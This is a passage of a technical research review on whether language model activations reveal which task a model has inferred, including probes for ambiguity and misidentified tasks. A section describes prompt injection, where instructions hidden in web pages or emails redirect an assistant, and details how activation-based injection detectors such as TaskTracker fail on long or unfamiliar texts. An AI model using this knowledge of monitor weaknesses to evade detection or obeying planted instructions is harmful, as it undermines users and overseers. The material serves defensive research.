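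These results are encouraging for premise 4, but the prompts differ from an ambiguous request. Each demonstration in a mixed list is clear, but no single task fits them all. The same is true of the AmbiguousICL prompts, which combine antonyms with translations. Even a perfect learner would split its prediction on such a list, because the next item could belong to either task. In an ambiguous request such as "aa → aaaa", one rule is right, but the example doesn't establish which.

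### Bayesian inference in small transformers

Researchers can't easily check whether a large language model weights possible tasks as Bayes' rule requires, because nobody knows the probabilities of all the tasks in its training data. They have therefore trained small transformers on synthetic tasks, where they can compute the right answer exactly.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, used two families of linear functions. Every answer was $w\cdot x$ for a hidden list of ten numbers $w$, but the first number was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other. For a prompt $P$, the ideal prediction is

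$$M(P)=\beta_1M_1(P)+\beta_2M_2(P),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the best predictions for each family and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the families' probabilities given the examples so far. The transformer's errors matched those of this ideal predictor almost exactly, however many examples the prompt contained.

Panwar and colleagues conclude that the model recognises and solves the task together, rather than one after the other, because the two are intertwined in the formula. That would make it harder to read the task separately. But a model can match a formula's output without computing it the same way, so $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ could still be present inside the model as separate quantities.

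Trained models differ in how they weigh tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on several synthetic problems, including predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. They compared the models with two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor uses only the urns that appeared in training and weights each by how well it fits the balls drawn so far. The generalising predictor allows for any urn and predicts mostly by counting colours.

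The models behaved mainly like either a memorising predictor or a generalising one. Training on a wider variety of urns favoured generalising, but at intermediate diversity, longer training could turn a generalising model back into a memorising one. A mixture would therefore not always reflect a lack of evidence, because a memorising model has to represent an unfamiliar urn as some combination of familiar ones, even when evidence is plentiful.

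### The geometry of known and new tasks

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the weights inside such models. In their simplest experiment, a small transformer saw rolls from one of three loaded dice and had to predict the next roll. They defined the task vector $\theta_k$ for die $k$ as the average activation on long sequences from that die, minus the average over all dice. They then described the activation after $t$ rolls as

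$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average activation at that position and $\nu_{s_t}$ depends only on the latest roll. The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to 1.

With three dice, the task vectors form a triangle. The activation starts near the middle and moves towards one corner as the rolls reveal which die is being used. Yan and colleagues computed the exact probability of each die after every roll, and the coefficients followed these probabilities closely. The same held for linear regression and for Markov chains, in which each token depends on the one before. The fit was poor in the last layers of the Markov model.

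They also changed the coefficients to random values and checked whether the model's predictions changed accordingly. The mismatch between the model's predictions and those implied by the new coefficients (0 is a perfect match) fell from 0.11 to 0.03 with the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 with Markov chains. In these models, an observer could read how unsure the model was between known tasks from a signal that affects the output.

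This is the strongest evidence for premise 4, but it depends on knowing the candidate tasks in advance. When Yan and colleagues trained models on a wide enough variety of tasks, the models also learned to handle new tasks, using other directions in the activations. These directions were nearly at right angles to the task vectors. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly at right angles too, so this alone would mean little, and they also removed each set of directions in turn. The table shows the share of the benefit from context that each removal eliminated.

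| Synthetic data | Task-vector directions removed: known tasks (%) | New tasks (%) | Other directions removed: known tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Linear regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

Figures above 100% mean that the predictions became worse than without any context. The separation is clear, but the coefficients can mislead. Because they must add up to 1, they divide all the weight among the known tasks even when the model is working on something else. A monitor should therefore also measure how much of the activation the known tasks do not explain.

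Some context doesn't reduce to a few task vectors. In another experiment, the hidden task was a long string of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens. The model tracked the whole sequence of brackets, and its activations didn't settle into a stable summary of the task.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. In 11 of 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, activations moved towards the correct task vector as the prompt gained demonstrations of familiar word tasks such as antonyms. They stayed nearly perpendicular to the task vectors when the tasks had an unnatural twist. Yan and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B statements from one of three personas. The coefficient for the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. Yan and colleagues had no exact probability to compare this coefficient with, and they did not change the coefficients in any pretrained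 model.

Large models may also weigh evidence incorrectly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context. It studied the kind of reasoning scientists do about hypotheses, and a model could be bad at that but good at working out which task a list of examples shows. Still, reading a coefficient of 0.7 in a large model as a 70% probability would be unwise. The coefficient may work as a score for ranking requests, once someone has checked it against cases with known answers.

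### Competing tasks in pretrained models

If a demonstration fits two tasks, signals for both may appear inside the model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found this in attention heads whose outputs describe the task in words. They applied the logit lens to individual heads of Llama 3.1 8B and found heads that favoured "opposite" in antonym prompts and "cities" in prompts about capitals. On average, 73% of the heads they identified for a task were the same whether the prompt used instructions or demonstrations.

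One prompt paired products with their makers. It contained "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile:". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, and the model answered "America" instead of the intended "Dodge". Across prompts with the misleading Hwasong-6 pair, the heads for the maker task were weaker than in clear prompts, and the heads for the country task were stronger.

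This looks much like a model that gives weight to two tasks and follows the wrong one. But the pair also adds a country's name to the prompt, which might strengthen words about countries without any change of task. A similar result on a task with lists of numbers makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

The signal for the intended task can be weak even when no other task competes with it. The model sometimes completed "Bluesmobile" with "The Blues Brothers", the film the car comes from, apparently because no task was strong enough to override the association. As the prompt gained demonstrations, accuracy on 14 of 17 tasks rose with the number or strength of the task heads. A monitor could therefore distinguish cases where two tasks are active from cases where none is.

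The blend can also shift before it reaches the last token. Wang and colleagues studied how demonstrations add up to a function vector. In ambiguous prompts, the relevant heads concentrated their attention on the decisive demonstrations, while in ordinary prompts they spread it almost evenly. They found no sign that one demonstration overrides the others at this stage, though they note that tasks may still compete in later layers. Every ambiguous prompt contained decisive demonstrations, so the experiment shows how a model resolves an ambiguity but not what its function vector looks like when it can't.

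### Other explanations for a mixed vector

If a monitor finds a vector halfway between those for tasks A and B, the model may be unsure which task to do, but there are at least four other possible reasons for the vector's position.

**A third task.** The model may have settled on a task that happens to lie between the two. In linear regression this is easy to see. If the weights for the two tasks are $w_A$ and $w_B$, a model that is evenly split and wants to minimise squared error should predict

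$$\tfrac12\,w_A\cdot x+\tfrac12\,w_B\cdot x=\left(\tfrac{w_A+w_B}{2}\right)\cdot x,$$

which is exactly what a confident model would predict if the true weights were the average. No single prediction can separate the two cases. Language models are easier to test because they assign probabilities to different answers. After "aa → aaaa", an unsure model should favour both "iii" and "ii", whereas a model with a third rule should favour some other answer.

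**A request for both tasks.** The user may want both tasks done, or the prompt may switch between them, as Xiong and colleagues' lists did. The model should then favour both answers, just as it might if it were unsure which task was meant. Adding a decisive demonstration helps distinguish the two cases. If the model is evenly split between two rules and only one can be right, a demonstration of B should lower the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.05, assuming the same 5% error rate. If the prompt is a list with 20 demonstrations of each task, one more for B lowers A's share only to 20 out of 41, or 0.49.

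With too few demonstrations, the model may not have formed a clear representation of any task. Its activation then lies near the average for all tasks, which can easily be midway between A and B. In the persona experiment, the coefficients started at 1/3 before the model had seen any statements, so these equal values reflected a lack of evidence rather than specific uncertainty between the three personas. When evidence is lacking, both answers should have low probability, and replacing the demonstrations with equally ambiguous ones should move the vector in all directions. If the model is unsure specifically between A and B, the vector should stay close to the line between them.

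**Averaging.** Xiong and colleagues' procedure for extracting a task vector averages the activations from 100 prompts. If they treated mixed prompts in the same way, the average would be halfway even if the model had settled on A in 50 prompts and B in the other 50. Their example with "91 + 83" shows that the output can be split in a single prompt, but not that the vector is. To check, one can compute a separate vector $v$ for each prompt and find its position on the line from $v_B$ to $v_A$:

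$$s=\frac{(v-v_B)\cdot(v_A-v_B)}{\lVert v_A-v_B\rVert^2}.$$

This value is 0 at B and 1 at A. Both explanations give an average of 0.5, but the values form two clusters near 0 and 1 if the model settles on one task for each prompt, and one cluster in the middle if it stays undecided on each.

The expected results are as follows:

| Reason for the halfway average | Vectors from single prompts | Answers with high probability | Effect of one decisive demonstration |
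|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure between A and B | Midway, near the line | A's and B's | Large move towards one task |
| Third task | Midway, perhaps off the line | The third task's | Depends on whether it fits the third task |
| Both tasks wanted | Midway, near the line | A's and B's | Small move |
| Too little evidence | Scattered around the average of all tasks | Neither A's nor B's | May begin to form a task |
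| Averaging over settled prompts | Near A or near B | One per prompt | Large move only where the model had settled on the other task |

Even a vector that passes all these tests might have no effect on the answer. The final check is to move the vector along the line and see whether the probabilities of the two answers change with it, as Yan and colleagues did in their small models.

Ordinary requests have no demonstrations to add or replace, but a clarifying phrase could serve the same purpose. For "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?", one could run the model on a copy ending "for the whole company" and another ending "for the Family of Apps segment", and use the two activations as $v_A$ and $v_B$. The original question would need a neutral ending of similar length, such as "according to its annual accounts", because extra words could move the activation on their own. If its activation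 then fell midway between the two and both income figures had high probability, the model would probably be uncertain between the two readings. None of these studies tried this, and it would work only if someone had already thought of both readings.

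## Recognising that the model has settled on the wrong task

Suppose someone ran that comparison on "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" and the activation was very close to the one for the Family of Apps segment. The model would have settled on the segment, so there would be no uncertainty to detect. That would be a misidentification if the user wanted the company total, and a good guess if the user wanted the segment figure. Premise 5 is that an observer can tell these cases apart by comparing the inferred task with something else.

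### Why activations alone can't show the error

Two users could type the same prompt, one wanting the total and the other the segment figure. The model would compute the same activations for both, apart from tiny numerical differences. Any detector that reads only those activations will therefore give the same result for both users and be wrong about one of them, even with a better probe or more training data.

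A formal definition of misunderstanding has the same consequence. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) measures the distance

$$D = d(M,\hat M)$$

between what the speaker meant, $M$, and what the listener reconstructed, $\hat M$. A misunderstanding counts as material once $D$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ that depends on the context. An internal reading can supply $\hat M$ at best, and calculating $D$ also requires $M$.

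The same work separately defines the risk of misunderstanding in a context $c$ as $\Pr[D\ge\tau\mid c]$. A detector could estimate this risk without knowing what a particular user meant. If 80% of people who ask for a company's operating income want the total, a model that has settled on the segment has probably misread the request, so it makes sense to check. But if the model settles on the total, the detector would not flag the mistake for the other 20%.

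Tests of behaviour alone need a reference too. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) counts a model as understanding users' intent if it responds identically to prompts with the same intent and differently to prompts with different intents. Researchers can apply this definition only if they already know which prompts share an intent. Even then, a model that always gave the segment figure to people who wanted the total, and vice versa, would meet it.

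*No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using its activations before it starts to answer. The probes worked across several sets of factual questions, though not on mathematical reasoning. But they may not detect a misunderstood request, because they were trained on questions with answer keys, which fix the intended task in advance. When a trivia question has only one meaning, a wrong answer usually means that the model lacks the fact. If a model knows both of Meta's figures, such a probe could give it a high score whichever one it was about to report.

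### Three possible references

An alarm could compare the inferred task with one the user stated earlier, a fixed list of permitted tasks, or the user's response to a description of the inferred task.

| Reference | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task stated earlier | The model switches task partway through | The model misread the request from the start | The user changes the request |
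| List of permitted tasks | The model takes up a task that nobody authorised | The model confuses two permitted tasks | The user asks for something new but legitimate |
| User's confirmation | The model misread the request from the start | The description omits the detail that matters, or the model switches task afterwards | The description is wrong although the model understood |

The first two references don't help with the question about Meta's income. If the model took the question to be about the segment from the beginning, the readings before and after it opens the accounts will agree. A list of permitted tasks for a financial assistant would surely include both company totals and segment figures. A monitor using such a list also needs a "none of these" option.

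Asking the user to confirm the task can reveal the error, but only if the question includes the detail that was misunderstood. Almost anyone would agree to "You want Meta's operating income for 2023", whichever figure they had in mind. Adding "for the Family of Apps segment only" would expose the misunderstanding, as long as the user knows what the segment is. The check also depends on software being able to describe the inferred task accurately, which is a separate problem.

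These references would work better together. Once a user confirms the description, the monitor could store the activation from that moment and compare later readings with it. Researchers have tested such before-and-after comparisons most thoroughly in computer security.

### TaskTracker

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an assistant reads for its user, and the assistant may follow them. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for signs of this in the model's activations and released their tools as TaskTracker. Instructions in the outside text didn't come from the user, so a detector can flag a new task without knowing exactly what the user wanted.

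They put the user's request into a template that prompted the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. They saved the activation at the last token, before the model wrote anything, and then did the same with the request and the outside text together. With $x_{\text{pri}}$ for the request alone and $x$ for the request plus the text, the signal is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Act}(x)-\mathrm{Act}(x_{\text{pri}}).$$

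One detector was a linear probe that classified $\Delta$ as clean or poisoned. The other was a small network that mapped activations to points. It was trained to place the point for the request alone close to the point for the request with clean text, and far from the point for the request with poisoned text. At test time, a large distance between the points for the first and second readings indicated that the task had drifted.

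The training data consisted of paragraphs paired with questions, and half of those paragraphs had ordinary instructions inserted. The test data contained kinds of insertion the detectors had not seen, including programming tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Across six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer, and the distance method at least 0.98. At the earliest layer, the linear probes scored only 0.62 to 0.83.

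Some of the tests used closely related tasks. In one, the user requested a translation into one language, and the inserted text contained an instruction to translate into a different one. A linear probe on Phi-3 3.8B scored 0.999 at the middle layers. In a second test, the clean and poisoned texts contained the same question, but the clean text included it as ordinary prose, along with its answer. The probe scored 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.99 at layer 15, so the middle layers distinguished an instruction from a mere mention of a question.

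The detectors may not have measured a change in the inferred task, because distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the planted instruction. A large distance might mean only that the model had come across an instruction. An alarm for misidentified tasks based on this signal would also go off when the model detected the instruction but correctly did not follow it.

One experiment suggests that the signal depends on how the model treats the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise chat logs, which are full of instructions to a chatbot. The average distance was 1.15 when the prompt said only that the text was a conversation. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt strongly emphasised ignoring any instructions in the text, about the same as the 0.55 for clean text. The researchers say they don't know whether the activations capture the meaning of the tasks or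 something structural, such as where instructions appear. They note that detection in early layers may support the structural explanation.

Even if the signal follows the task, the method treats the first reading as correct, so it would find no drift if the model had misread the user's own request.

### The same kind of probe on new data

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, retested TaskTracker on other datasets and got much worse results. They were promoting a rival detector, so they had little incentive to find the best settings for TaskTracker. This table converts their error rates into the share of texts that it flagged:

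| Dataset | Clean texts flagged (%) | Poisoned texts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 5 | 91 |
| Dolly | 0 | 31 |
| MMLU | 3 | 91 |
| BoolQ | 0 | 54 |
| Musique (long texts) | 86 | 78 |
| NarrativeQA (long texts) | 71 | 66 |

On the two sets of long texts, TaskTracker flagged clean texts more often than poisoned ones. A different threshold would change these figures, but Zou and colleagues found no threshold that kept the rates of both misses and false alarms low across the four sets of short texts.

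They also argue that detectors of task changes may fail when the planted instruction is closely related to the user's request. The poisoned long texts are an example, because their planted instruction was to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question. But this closeness can't explain the false alarms on clean long texts, which contained no planted instruction. The difference between the two readings apparently also depends a good deal on the text itself, such as its length.

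*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how easily this happens with probes that use a single reading. The study used simulated agents for banking, travel and office tasks. The usual test compares moments when an agent has just read a planted instruction with other moments from the same attacked conversations. Seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text lengths gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test, without any activations.

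Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with a clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the planted text. In applications included in the training data, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. When Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data as negatives, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. False alarms stayed low in new applications, but the retrained probes detected only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

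Kale and Vishwanath note that TaskTracker avoids part of this problem because both of its readings come from the same conversation. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share but leaves what the outside text adds. For a misidentification detector, a suitable comparison would be a nearly identical request that the model had understood correctly.

A probe's performance on familiar data is a poor guide to its performance on new data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets and found that ordinary cross-validation gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than tests on datasets the probes hadn't seen. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with more than 98% accuracy on familiar data lost between 15 and 99 points on new data. Probes trained on ordinary tool use may also fail under adversarial conditions. Bhandari and Lingthep found this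 when conflicting system instructions misled an agent (*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, 2026).

Prompting the model before taking the reading can recover some of the loss. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, then read the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. The labels "malicious" and "benign" worked little better than the meaningless labels A and B, so the gain seems to come from asking for a classification at all. TaskTracker's template similarly prompts the model to list its requests, but in preliminary tests on Mistral 7B, probes on individual layers worked equally well without it.

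### A vector for the wrong task in a model doing the right one

A comparison also fails if the reading identifies the wrong task. *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* describes function vectors that passed the usual tests but still misrepresented what the model was doing. The task for the model, Llama-3.2-3B, was to move a fixed number of months forward. For example, given "March: June" and "April: July", it should answer "February" with "May".

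There are twelve such tasks, one for each shift $k$ from 0 to 11. The study extracted their vectors from prompts that used all twelve months or only some of them. It kept the number of examples per prompt the same, so prompts drawn from fewer months repeated them more often. The smaller sets were meant as controls in an investigation of whether the twelve vectors lie on a circle, as the months themselves do in some models. (They did not.)

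The vectors went through three standard checks:

1. Can the model do the task from the examples? It could, with at least 38% accuracy on every shift in every set, compared with an average of 8% without examples.
2. Is the vector stable? Vectors from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 for the full set and 0.99 for the smaller sets.
3. Does the vector affect the output? Even for the worst set, injecting the vectors into prompts without examples raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%.

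The failure became visible when the researchers looked at which months the model produced after an injection. Vectors from the smaller sets often made it name a month next to the one in the query, whatever the shift was meant to be. To measure this they used a margin score. If $c_k$ is the share of correct answers for shift $k$, and $n_k$ is the share of answers that name the month just before or after the query, then

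$$m=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=2}^{10}(c_k-n_k).$$

The sum leaves out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which a neighbouring month is the right answer or very close to it. A score of 1 means the vector always produces the intended shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour. For the query "February" with a shift of three, "May" counts towards $c_3$, "January" and "March" count towards $n_3$, and "August" counts towards neither.

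| Months in the examples | Average number of different months per prompt | Model's accuracy on its weakest shift | Margin of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The model itself had learned the shifts. It was tested on months that were not inputs in that prompt's examples, and it was no less accurate on months that appeared nowhere in them. Yet in the September–December set, 95% of the answers after an injection were neighbouring months. Unfamiliar queries can't explain this failure, because when the query was one of those four months, every answer was a neighbouring month.

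The third check did not detect this because it averaged over all twelve shifts. A model that was always right for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 and always wrong for the other nine would score 3/12, or 25%, almost exactly the 26% measured. Without an injection, the model tended to repeat the month in the query, which is correct only for a shift of 0 and gives 1/12, or 8%. The tripling in accuracy could therefore come entirely from the three shifts that are easiest to confuse with "neighbouring month".

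The study suggests that a prompt with few distinct months leaves the task underdetermined, and that the vector then encodes a blend of "next item" and "previous item". This fits the margins but doesn't explain how the model still gets the right answer. Presumably the size of the shift reaches the output by a route that the vector doesn't capture. Changing the injection layer or strength did not fix the vectors in any of 672 settings.

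Suppose a monitor extracts one of these vectors and injects it to identify its task. The user asked for a shift of three months, but the reading is "neighbouring month", so the monitor raises an alarm. On January–June prompts, where the model got at least 83% of the answers right for every shift, most such alarms would be false. The reading would differ from the user's request, but it would not be the task that the model was performing.

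The monitor could also make the opposite error and miss a real misreading. A developer might store one of these vectors under the label "three months later" because it passed all three checks. If the model later misread a request and looked for a neighbouring month, its vector might match the stored one, and the monitor would report no problem.

This result comes from only one model and one family of tasks, and the vectors were averaged over a hundred prompts, whereas a monitor would have only one. The negative margins also concern function vectors made by Todd and colleagues' method. Whole activations, extracted by Hendel and colleagues' method, had hardly any effect for the middle shifts, and their margins were negative even for the full set of months. A vector that causes the wrong behaviour when injected could still contain information about the right shift, which a probe might detect.

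The margin score is easy to adapt, but someone has to think of the likely confusion beforehand. For Meta's income, one would inject the vector for "company total" into questions about other companies, then subtract the share of answers that give the largest segment's figure from the share that give the total. The score should leave out companies with only one segment, because both tasks have the same answer for them.

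### Finding real misidentifications to test on

Testing a detector of misidentified tasks requires cases in which the model is known to have done the wrong task, and a wrong answer alone doesn't establish this. *BDH-CQ* (2026) analyses several hundred failures on puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids. Many of the wrong grids had the right dimensions and differed from the correct one in only a few cells, but *BDH-CQ* notes that such patterns don't identify the rule the model followed. At least one puzzle also had an official answer that contradicted its own examples, so an answer may be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

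A wrong task is easier to recognise when it produces a distinctive answer. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports that models asked to paraphrase the sentence "Write a creative poem about a turtle" often wrote a poem instead. The paper introduces a benchmark for studying such errors, in which a model sees a text and four instructions and has to choose the instruction that would have produced the text. One score measures how often the model chooses any of the four, and another measures how often it chooses the right one.

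The ratio of these scores helps distinguish doing the wrong task from lacking skill. When the three wrong instructions came from unrelated tasks, Mistral 7B chose one of the four instructions only 53% of the time, but 89% of its choices were right, so most of its errors were failures to choose any of the four. On a harder version, in which the instructions differed only in details such as the number of words, GPT-4o chose one of the four 98% of the time, but only half of its choices were right, so nearly all of its errors were wrong choices.

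These models are old, but the method is still useful. The failures to choose need sorting first, because they include refusals and suggested alternatives as well as cases where the model followed one of the four instructions. A probe trained on the remaining cases could detect the poem task in every run, because the words "write a creative poem" are in the prompt whether the model paraphrases them or obeys them. The comparison therefore has to be between runs with the same embedded instruction but different outcomes.

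In other cases the model has the right general task but may have the wrong rule. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 demonstrations of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They edited some of the sentences and updated the labels to match, for example changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence that called a film wonderful. Every demonstration was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, in some cases below what it was with no demonstrations.

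Each demonstration and query included an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis, so the models probably hadn't lost track of the general task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited sentences made reversal look like part of the rule, and that the models then applied it to sentences with similar wording. If so, a monitor that reported "sentiment analysis" would be right but miss the problem, because the inferred and intended tasks would differ only in a detail that the label leaves out, much as "operating income" covers both of Meta's figures.

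They measure the usefulness of demonstration $i$ in a set $D$ by the change in the error rate $R$ when they remove it:

$$\Delta R_i = R(D\setminus i)-R(D).$$

A correct demonstration with a negative $\Delta R_i$ does harm. Such demonstrations could help to find test cases, because removing one gives a second prompt that is nearly identical, specifies the same task and sometimes leads to a different answer. Comparing the activations from the two prompts might show whether the model had switched to a different rule or had only become less accurate.

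### The experiment nobody has done

No published study appears to have tested whether activations reveal confirmed cases where a model misidentified the task but can do the intended one. The closest is an analysis by Yang and colleagues. When prompts included the misleading pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea", attention heads for the intended task were weaker and those for a competing task were stronger.

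That analysis compared groups of prompts with and without the misleading pair. It didn't test whether the heads' activity could be used to identify individual requests that the model had misread, and a detector could have separated the groups by the presence of the misleading pair alone. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used prompts that had produced wrong answers and replaced the task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers, which suggests that a weak task signal caused at least some of the failures. Limiting this experiment to confirmed misreadings would make it more informative.

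A direct test could use questions like the one about Meta, in an open model whose activations researchers can read:

1. Collect a few hundred companies whose total operating income differs from that of their largest segment. Keep those for which the model gives both figures correctly when the question says which one to give. This holds skill constant.
2. Write requests that indicate the intended figure only weakly, for instance by mentioning earlier in the conversation that the user is comparing whole companies. Record the intention before running the model, and include requests for each figure.
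3. Count an error as a likely misidentification only if the answer is exactly the other figure. Instructional accuracy would not help here, because both figures are the right kind of answer. The model could also have copied the wrong row, so check how often it gives a third figure from the same table. If it almost never does, careless copying is an unlikely explanation.
4. Train a probe to distinguish the two tasks using only clearly worded questions. Apply it to the weakly worded requests just before the model starts its answer.
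5. Among requests with the same intended figure, measure how well the probe separates those the model misread from those it understood. The two groups should have similar lengths, formats and positions of the clue.
6. In the misread cases, move the activation towards the intended task and see whether the model gives the intended figure. If the probe had already indicated the intended task, the model probably went wrong later.

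The probe should be compared with a classifier that uses only the text of the request, and with the probabilities that the model assigns to the two figures just before it answers. If either does as well as the probe, there is little reason to read the activations. A further test should use a pair of tasks left out of training, such as gross and net pay. This would require a method that can learn to detect a new task from a few clear examples, because a probe trained to recognise company totals has no label for net pay.

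In the last stage, researchers would give the alarm a reference for what the user intended and count its mistakes. Using the recorded intentions as the reference, they could measure how many misreadings the alarm catches and how often it interrupts a user the model had understood. They could then use real users' answers to a confirmation question instead, to see how many errors people miss when they approve a description too quickly.

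## Probes trained to detect ambiguous requests

An ambiguity probe classifies a request as ambiguous or clear without naming the competing readings, so it doesn't need a list of candidate tasks. A monitor that compares the inferred task with such a list can only catch confusions that someone has foreseen. If the probe worked on new requests, an assistant could check what a user meant by "operating income" even if no one had thought of Meta's segments beforehand.

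Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* that probes can detect ambiguous questions with 91% to 97% accuracy, and that most of the signal comes from one to three numbers in each model's activations. If those numbers represent ambiguity, it would be one of the easiest things to read inside a language model.

### How the probe works

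The training questions come in pairs from two datasets. For AmbigQA, annotators picked out questions with several plausible readings and rewrote each to fit a single reading. "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" became "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" In SituatedQA, the missing detail is a time or a place, so adding "in Russia" makes "Who was the president in 1989?" clear. Zhang and colleagues labelled the originals ambiguous and the rewrites clear. From each dataset, they used 400 questions of each kind for training and 1,000 of each for testing.

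They ran each question through the model and averaged the activations at layer 14 over all $T$ tokens of the prompt:

$$\bar h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t .$$

They then trained the simplest kind of probe, a logistic regression with weights $w$, to predict the label from this average. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B.

To find out where the signal was, they ranked the dimensions of the activation, which they call neurons, by the size of their weights in $w$. (Many papers reserve "neuron" for units inside a layer's feed-forward network.) They then added random noise to the top-ranked neurons to see how many it took for the probe's accuracy to collapse. It took one neuron each in Mistral and Gemma and three in Llama, and they were the same neurons on both datasets.

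The noise test adds little to the ranking, because noise of size $\epsilon$ in dimension $i$ shifts the probe's score by $w_i\epsilon$. A neuron with a large weight is bound to cause a large disturbance, whatever it represents. Retraining the probe on these neurons alone is a better test:

| Model | Ambiguity neurons | AmbigQA: all dimensions (%) | AmbigQA: ambiguity neurons only (%) | SituatedQA: all dimensions (%) | SituatedQA: ambiguity neurons only (%) |
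|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 90.7 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 97.1 | 96.9 |

A single number from the 4,096 in Mistral's internal representation can distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones about 90% of the time. Probes trained on one dataset also worked well on the other.

Zhang and colleagues also tested several existing methods on the same models, most of which prompt the model to judge the question or to ask for clarification. These scored between 47% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. However, the probes had the advantage of 800 labelled examples, and the comparison didn't include a classifier trained on the same examples using only the text of the question. Such a classifier might do well just by using length, because every clear question is a rewrite that adds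 detail, which usually makes it longer. Both of the rewrites quoted above are two words longer than the originals.

### Massive activations

Dimension 2070 had already appeared in research on a different subject. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a handful of values in a model's activations are enormously larger than the rest. A value counts as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least around a thousand times the median. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest reached about 7,000, against a median of 0.3. These values occur in a few fixed dimensions, and in Mistral 7B the dimension is 2070. They occur at very few tokens, usually the first token, a punctuation mark or a word such as "of".

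If the ambiguity neuron were equally likely to be any of the 4,096 dimensions, the chance of a match would be 1 in 4,096. The two papers used different versions of Mistral 7B (the original v0.1 and the instruction-trained v0.3), but this probably doesn't undermine the match, because Sun and colleagues found that instruction training left the positions of massive activations largely unchanged. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the v0.3 model has them too.

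Massive activations appear to carry no information about the text. When Owen and colleagues replaced them in Mistral 7B v0.3 with their average values, the model predicted text exactly as well as before. When they set the activations to zero instead, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 5 to 26,000,000. The model evidently needs the values, but only as constants. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, reached a similar conclusion about whole tokens. In Llama 2 7B, after the rescaling at the start of each layer, the activation of a token with a massive value was almost identical from one text to another, and they could replace it with a stored average without hurting the model's performance.

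*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one or two early layers add the massive values, which persist until late layers cancel them. Layer 14, where Zhang and colleagues trained their main probes, is well within that range in a 32-layer model.

### How a constant can measure length

A constant can't help to classify questions by itself, but averaging over the prompt changes that. Suppose one token has a massive value $M$ in dimension $j$ and the other tokens have ordinary values. The average is then

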